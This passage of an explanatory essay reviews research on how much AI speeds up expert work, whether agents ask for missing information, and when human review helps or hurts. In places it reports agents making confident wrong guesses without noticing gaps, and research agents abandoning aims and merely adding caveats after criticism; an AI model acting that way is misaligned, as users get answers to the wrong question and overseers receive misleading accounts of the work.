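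Some posts claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects that METR itself had called the data too compromised to give a reliable result. The arithmetic is also wrong, because someone who needs 18% less time per task completes about 22% more tasks per hour.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's published data, estimates how much the missing tasks might matter. It found that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, although TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger. TFD estimated a reduction of about 20% by assuming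 that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually much. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and doesn't present the result as a best guess.

### Surveys and transcripts

Surveys avoid having to ask people to work without AI, but they depend on people knowing how much it helps them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

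METR warns that these answers may be inaccurate, since developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

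Besides wishful thinking, another cause of the difference between speed and value is that AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even though they aren't worth much, like building an interactive chart that nobody asked for. The chart might have taken a day by hand, but making it with AI isn't worth a day's work, because nobody would have spent a day on it.

METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work without AI. By this measure, AI made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because the staff specialise in their work and would have been faster than a typical engineer. Ignoring this fast baseline makes AI look more useful to experts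 than it is. The person with the largest time saving usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and one and a half.

AI also increases the amount of code developers write more than the amount of work they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, increased the number of changes they saved by 180% in total, but the number of projects by only 50%. A developer who judges progress by the number of changes could easily overestimate how much more is getting finished.

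METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster, and randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI best. The result shows how much a better model helps people who already use AI, but not how they would have done without AI.

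Evidence from inside an AI company also points to large gains by late 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of that acceleration. The estimate covers a whole organisation of experts, so it doesn't show which of them gained most, and they had far better tools than the 2025 developers. But this evidence and the follow-up experiment together make it unlikely that AI still slows down most experienced developers.

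### Evidence that experience helps

A study of Cursor users suggests that experience can be an advantage with agents. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analysed data from 1,000 organisations after Cursor introduced its agent in November 2024. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the results. Once the agent became the default, organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more code changes per week than expected, based on a comparison group. They didn't undo significantly more changes in the following six months.

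Developers with more work experience accepted the agent's code more often. An extra 6.6 years was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, even after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines as a person types, less experienced workers accepted more. One explanation is that an agent needs a description of the whole task, and experienced people are better at giving one. They were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the results. But LeadDev reports that nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent were requests to write code.

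The acceptance rate is a doubtful measure of success, though. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but that probably doesn't mean they got better code. They may have had easier tasks or lower standards, or been less able to spot mistakes. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't show that anyone finished sooner. The METR developers, who accepted less than half of the code they got, were very experienced and had unusually high standards.

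The two studies also measured different kinds of experience. Sarkar counted years of work, while the METR developers stood out for how well they knew one codebase. Years of work can teach someone to break a problem into parts and describe them clearly, which helps when using an agent on any project. Knowing one codebase well helps with that too, but it also makes working without AI much faster.

Developers may need time to learn what to delegate to each new model. Sarkar and Cursor later studied 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, when two much better models came out. According to Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, developers at first gave the new models more of the same work, and gave them harder tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests increased by 22% and complex ones by 68%. Cursor sells the product, and these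 figures measure use, not results. If the delay reflects learning, the developers in METR's first trial may still have been learning what to delegate, because Cursor had made its agent the default in February 2025 and they completed most of their tasks in February and March.

### When experience hinders and when it helps

The 2025 trial's result and Anthropic's finding that people who knew their subject had more success with Claude Code can both be true, because the two studies made different comparisons. METR compared experts using AI with the same experts working alone, while Anthropic compared experts with novices who also had AI. In the time budget, AI adds ten minutes to the expert's work and takes 22 minutes off the newcomer's, but the expert still finishes sooner, in 70 minutes compared with the newcomer's 128.

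The budget can be written as a formula for the time that AI saves:

Time saved = B − (S + W + C + pR)

B is the time the person would need without AI. S, W and C are the times spent specifying, waiting and checking, p is the chance that a repair is needed, and R is the time a repair takes. Experience reduces B, which leaves less time to save. It also tends to reduce S, C, p and R, which makes working with AI faster. Experience increases the saving only if the second effect is larger.

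The loss of B is likely to be larger when the task is small and familiar, because the expert could finish it in the time it takes to explain. It is also likely to be larger when much of the information the agent needs isn't written down, because the expert has to explain it or repair the result. The accountant can probably reconcile thirty petty-cash payments by hand in less time than it would take to explain to an agent how her office records them.

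Experience is more likely to help with a large task, or one just outside the person's routine. For example, reconciling three years of payments for a company her firm has just bought would take the accountant weeks by hand. With an agent, she would spend a few hours explaining and checking, because she can still tell it which differences matter and knows where to look for errors.

Better models mainly reduce p, which helps experts only up to a point. Even if the agent never needed a repair, the expert in the time budget would still spend 50 minutes on a task that takes her 60 alone, 40 of them on specifying and checking. To save much more of her time, she would need an agent that could work out most of the requirements itself and whose results she could trust with less checking.

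## Can the AI supply the judgement itself?

An agent that could work out what its user needed, and reliably check its own results, would supply judgement as well as execution. People who doubt that AI can do this usually rely on some version of a four-part argument:

1. Good results depend on information or aims that the model lacks.
2. The model can't get them by inference, by searching or by asking.
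3. The person has them, and can state them or at least recognise a good result.
4. The person's involvement therefore makes the result better than the AI-alone baseline.

The first three claims are not enough to support the conclusion. The accountant could give the agent information about the late refunds that it had no way to get, but then overrule twenty correct matches. Each claim can also be true of one task and false of another, so evidence about one kind of work may not apply to another.

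### What the model lacks

A model can learn general expertise in training. This is knowledge that many people share, such as how to treat payments that straddle a month end. Public text would not reveal local facts, such as one firm's sales office entering refunds late, so somebody has to give the model these facts or access to them. The same goes for preferences, since two equally well-run firms may want different reports.

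In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from requests that agents could otherwise handle, then let the agents ask a simulated user questions. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of 100 requests. It had succeeded on all 100 when no details were missing.

| What the request lacked | Could not ask | Could ask |
|---|---|---|
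| Background, such as jargon or business knowledge | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| The goal | 42.3% | 73.1% |
| Which file, system or data to use | 40.8% | 83.7% |
| Thresholds, limits or methods | 36.7% | 77.5% |
| All requests | 47.0% | 78.0% |

Missing background hardly mattered, as one would expect if models already have most general expertise. But judging by the percentages, only about a dozen requests lacked background. Pu and colleagues also chose half of the 100 requests because agents had always failed without the missing detail. The table is therefore better evidence of which gaps are hard to fill than of how often ordinary requests fail.

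Some of the information a model lacks doesn't exist yet, like the accountant's one-pound tolerance before she chose it. An agent could have predicted her choice, but she might have chosen differently after seeing the list.

Models therefore lack something important in a lot of office work, mainly knowledge of local facts and preferences. This is much less true of a self-contained job whose user will accept any good result, like the video Mollick requested.

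### Whether the model can find out

Agents can look up some of the missing information. *AM-Bench* and *LHAW* removed information that the agent needed, but in real work that information may be in a contract or last year's accounts. The agent has to ask for anything it can't find.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of asking for missing information. It used 500 reports of problems in real software projects, and had GPT-4o summarise each one so vaguely that an agent shouldn't be able to solve the problem from the summary. Agents got the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full report. The simulated user answered questions from the report, and if the answer wasn't there, said it didn't have the information.

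Every model solved more problems when it could ask questions, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, compared with about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and only 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. To ask good questions, the Claude Sonnet models first explored the code, then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

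However, the instructions in this condition told the agent that details were missing and required it to ask about them. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask, most models did badly. When told to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the vague summaries. With a stronger instruction, that success depended on having every relevant detail, it failed to ask about 18% of them and asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction.

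Newer models ask questions more readily, but how often they ask varies by model and task. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts at coding tasks, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its attempts and its success rate did not improve, though it had done better than GPT-5.2 without asking.

An agent shouldn't ask about everything, because each question interrupts somebody. Suppose a wrong guess would take an hour to repair and a question would take four minutes of the accountant's time. The agent should ask if its guess has more than a 4/60 (about 7%) chance of being wrong. An agent that is right 95% of the time can reasonably go ahead. An agent that estimates its accuracy at 95% but is right only 60% of the time will go ahead too, and its guesses will take an average of 24 minutes each to repair.

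Agents seem to adjust somewhat for how disruptive a question would be. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124. It completed less of the work in the second case, but each question was more useful.

This weighing only works for gaps that the agent suspects. Huang and colleagues found that even much newer models seldom asked about missing constraints. Pu and colleagues found that a vague expression such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, whereas not mentioning the file could alert them that something was missing.

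The same failure can be hard to spot in a written report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. When the researchers removed a question's scope, such as the period or country, or replaced its technical terms with everyday words, the answers became less useful to the person who had asked, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. The agents usually filled the gap from their general knowledge, with no sign that they had noticed it. Checking every citation might therefore not reveal that a report answers the wrong question.

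Developers can train agents to ask better questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering 85.6% of vague requests, and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. How often agents ask also depends on the harness, the software that runs them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents given incomplete requests asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

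All these experiments used simulated users or none. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CollabSkill* that simulated users tend to be excessively cooperative. A real finance director may take a day to reply, or reply "whatever you think". Claude's interviews in Project Deal at least show that a model can collect preferences from real people before it starts work.

Models can recover much of the information they lack by asking for it. The gaps that are hardest to fill are the ones they don't detect. An agent that asks still depends on a person, but perhaps only for facts. For example, telling it which of two files is current takes knowledge but hardly any judgement.

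### Whether the person can supply it

People often can't state what they need at first, but can do so after seeing an answer. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. In 203 cases, the researcher rewrote a question after reading the reply, and 176 of the rewritten questions included information missing from the original. Of these, 45% added the scope, 37% added technical terms and 33% added preferences about the answer.

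Technical terms are the hardest case for the argument. A beginner may not know the term that would lead to the right studies, and asking won't help if the person has no answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a similar problem when one model asked detailed questions about the code that the person reporting a fault probably couldn't answer. In such cases, the model may be better able than the person to identify what the person needs.

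People usually find it easier to recognise a good result than to describe one, but they can't always recognise one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment with older AI systems that illustrates this, in which people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and identified birds from photographs. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

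| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People judging the hotel reviews alone did little better than chance, so they had little skill to contribute. With the AI's help they did much better than alone, but worse than if they had accepted its answer every time. On the birds, people were good enough to tell when the AI was wrong, and the two together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

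Relying on AI may gradually weaken this ability. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers use an unfamiliar Python library, and those given an AI assistant scored about 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards. The critic jenniferplusplus, in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects that the group without AI also lacked ordinary aids such as code completion, and that an immediate quiz is a poor test of learning. How people used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and those who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, but these groups had only seven and four members. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites similar evidence from medicine. After a group of doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, the share of unaided examinations in which they found a type of precancerous growth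 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Yao's own study of 10,419 competitive programmers found slightly slower improvement among those whose practice looked more AI-assisted, but no clear effect among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show mathematically how better AI could make the problem worse by giving people more reason to delegate, so that they practise less. Their model is theoretical and uses no data. The evidence so far suggests a real risk that depends heavily on how people use the tool.

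### Whether people improve on the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

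The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether people or the AI did better alone, which matches the hotel and bird results. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

Most of those experiments predate today's language models, so the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found much the same pattern in 420 newer papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which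 take time to appear, so it probably contains little evidence about the models of late 2026.

The comparison is also harsh. A firm can pick the better of the two only if it knows in advance which that is, and taking the higher of two uncertain averages slightly overstates how well the better one performs. In over 95% of the systems in the earlier review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which may be a poor way to combine them. In the newer review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other differences between the experiments.

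A little algebra shows why reviewing an AI's work can do harm. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

and the reviewer helps only if

(1 − a)c > ad

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to about 83%. At 91%, the reviewer makes almost no difference, and at 99%, the reviewer lowers accuracy to under 95%. The reviewer is equally skilled in all three cases, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

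This treats all mistakes as equally serious. With the 99% model, the reviewer spoils about ten answers for each one rescued, so the review is worthwhile only if a rescue does more than ten times as much good as a spoiled answer does harm. That could be true of a missed tumour, but probably not of a £3 bank charge. The accountant can also improve her odds by checking only the payments dated the 31st, where she has good reason to expect errors.

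In the KPMG study, 24.1% of the junior staff fell below the AI-alone baseline, but about half beat it. In the experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, people working with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone, even though GPT-4o alone outscored the average person. So people don't necessarily make the results worse when they work with an AI that is more skilled than the average person.

The most favourable figures come from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. According to VentureBeat, the company gave three leading models of 2025 more than 300 real jobs posted by clients. With expert feedback, which took about 20 minutes a round, Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 64% to 93% on data science jobs. GPT-5's rose from 30% to 50% in engineering and architecture, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 17% to 31% in sales and marketing.

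Upwork makes money by selling human experts' work, so it benefits from this conclusion. VentureBeat also mentions no comparison with agents that tried again without feedback or got feedback from another AI, so some of the improvement might have happened without the experts. Still, the gains were large enough that the experts probably contributed something. The jobs were simple, well defined and cost under $500, so most of the framing was probably complete before the agents started.

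AI working alone has improved since then. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, such as architecture and video, from start to finish. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the record. These projects differ from Upwork's, so the rates aren't comparable with those above. But the rise shows how quickly a measured benefit of human help could go out of date, although AI still failed at most of these projects.

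The AI that works best with people is not always the one that works best alone. Shao and colleagues paired 93 workers with agents on tasks from their own occupations. Of three similar agents, Claude Code did best when paired with a worker, although OpenAI's Codex outperformed it when each worked alone. A fair test of whether people add anything would therefore compare the best human-AI combination with the best agent working alone, even if the two use different models.

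### Choosing what to try in research

Research depends heavily on judgement, because somebody has to decide which questions and methods deserve months of work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI's judgement using two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its work.

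The people supplied the questions, the budget and the standard. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

The agents' initial ideas were much like those of the original authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, took the poor results as evidence against them, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They spent less than half of their model-use budget. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

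The AI reviewers could verify that the papers weren't good enough, but the agents couldn't turn that criticism into a better plan, even though these two abilities usually go together. Making a better plan is closer to the opportunity judgement in *Bicycles for the Mind*, where a tool that supplied this judgement could make the person's own ability redundant. An experienced supervisor might have helped a good deal by telling the agents on the second day to start again with real data.

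The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two questions is also a very small sample. But given the low scores and the unused budget, reviewer bias alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Some research problems have a more measurable goal, such as making a small model train faster. The researchers supply the goal and the measure of success, and the agents supply the ideas. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of this kind.

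Good results don't necessarily take a new idea, though. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a research problem that let them keep measuring their progress, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful runs combined ingredients similar to those in published work. Agents in the company's earlier experiments had also struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on other people's submissions, so this time it gave them no internet access. The company did find large differences between models at every stage, including which experiments they chose to run. If better models choose better experiments, this sort of judgement is improving along with their other abilities.

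AI companies say their models work more independently in the companies' own research. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Anthropic says, according to the same report, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in some of its work. That is far below the 70% of planning decisions that users made in the Claude Code study, although the two figures probably count different things. The small share that people make could also include the most important decisions, such as which model to train.

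In mathematics, people can have less to contribute. For example, a mathematician might pick a famous conjecture and guide the early work, and an AI might then find most of the proof.

The mathematician supplies the problem and the first direction, and the AI does much of the rest. That work takes a great deal of judgement about method, because finding a proof means choosing which approaches to pursue and which to drop. If the proof is in Lean, a computer can check every step, so people only have to confirm that it proves the intended statement.

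Such a proof would be much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose problems, because mathematicians already agree that a famous conjecture is worth proving, and its statement is exact. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and had no program to check whether they had found one. Without a run by the AI alone for comparison, it would also be unclear whether the AI needed the mathematician's early guidance or only reached the proof sooner with it.

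These cases suggest that AI is strongest where somebody can state the goal exactly and check the answer mechanically, and weaker where it has to decide what makes a piece of work worth doing. But Prime Intellect's agents could measure their progress and still found no fundamentally new method, so a measurable goal isn't enough to produce original ideas.

### Who decides and who answers for it

Suppose a model could predict the finance director's wishes perfectly. Without asking her, it could predict that she would accept a tolerance of £1 but not £2, and that she would write off a disputed £240 charge rather than argue with the bank for another month. Every result would be the one she would have chosen. Her judgement would no longer be necessary in the first two senses, because the AI alone would do well enough and she couldn't improve on its work.

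It would still be unclear whether the model may write off the £240. A colleague who knows her equally well can't sign in her place unless she or the firm has given permission. Her decision counts because of her position, and predicting it accurately doesn't give anyone else that position.

Predicting what people want doesn't settle whose wishes matter. The director may want to write off a charge while the accountant wants to fight it, and a model that predicts both wishes perfectly has predicted only that they disagree. The firm has rules about who decides, and someone with the authority to make those rules made them.

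Someone also has to answer for the decision. If the auditors object, they will expect a person at the firm to explain the write-off and correct it. The model might explain it better than the director could, but it can't lose its job or repay the money. The firm could take responsibility for its software, as it does for a faulty calculator, and that seems right for small sums and routine matches. People at the firm would still be answerable for choosing the software and for the limits they set on it.

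What workers want from AI may also differ from what they think it can do. After working with agents, participants in the study by Shao and colleagues believed that agents could act more independently than they had thought, but didn't want them to have any more independence in work they found meaningful. The study doesn't show whether this preference was justified.

Giving a person the final say can reduce accuracy. If a hotel website required a person to make the final decision on every suspicious review, and its staff performed like the people in the experiment, accuracy would fall from 73% to 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some work can't be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and in such cases the loss may be worth accepting. But requiring a person to sign off doesn't guarantee that they exercise any judgement, since an accountant can approve 4,000 matches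 without reading them.

She could use that authority more sensibly by deciding less often. She might let the agent settle every difference under £50, require it to ask about anything larger, and review a sample of its decisions each quarter. An agent that predicted her wishes perfectly would never give her a reason to change those limits, but she would still have set them and could withdraw them.
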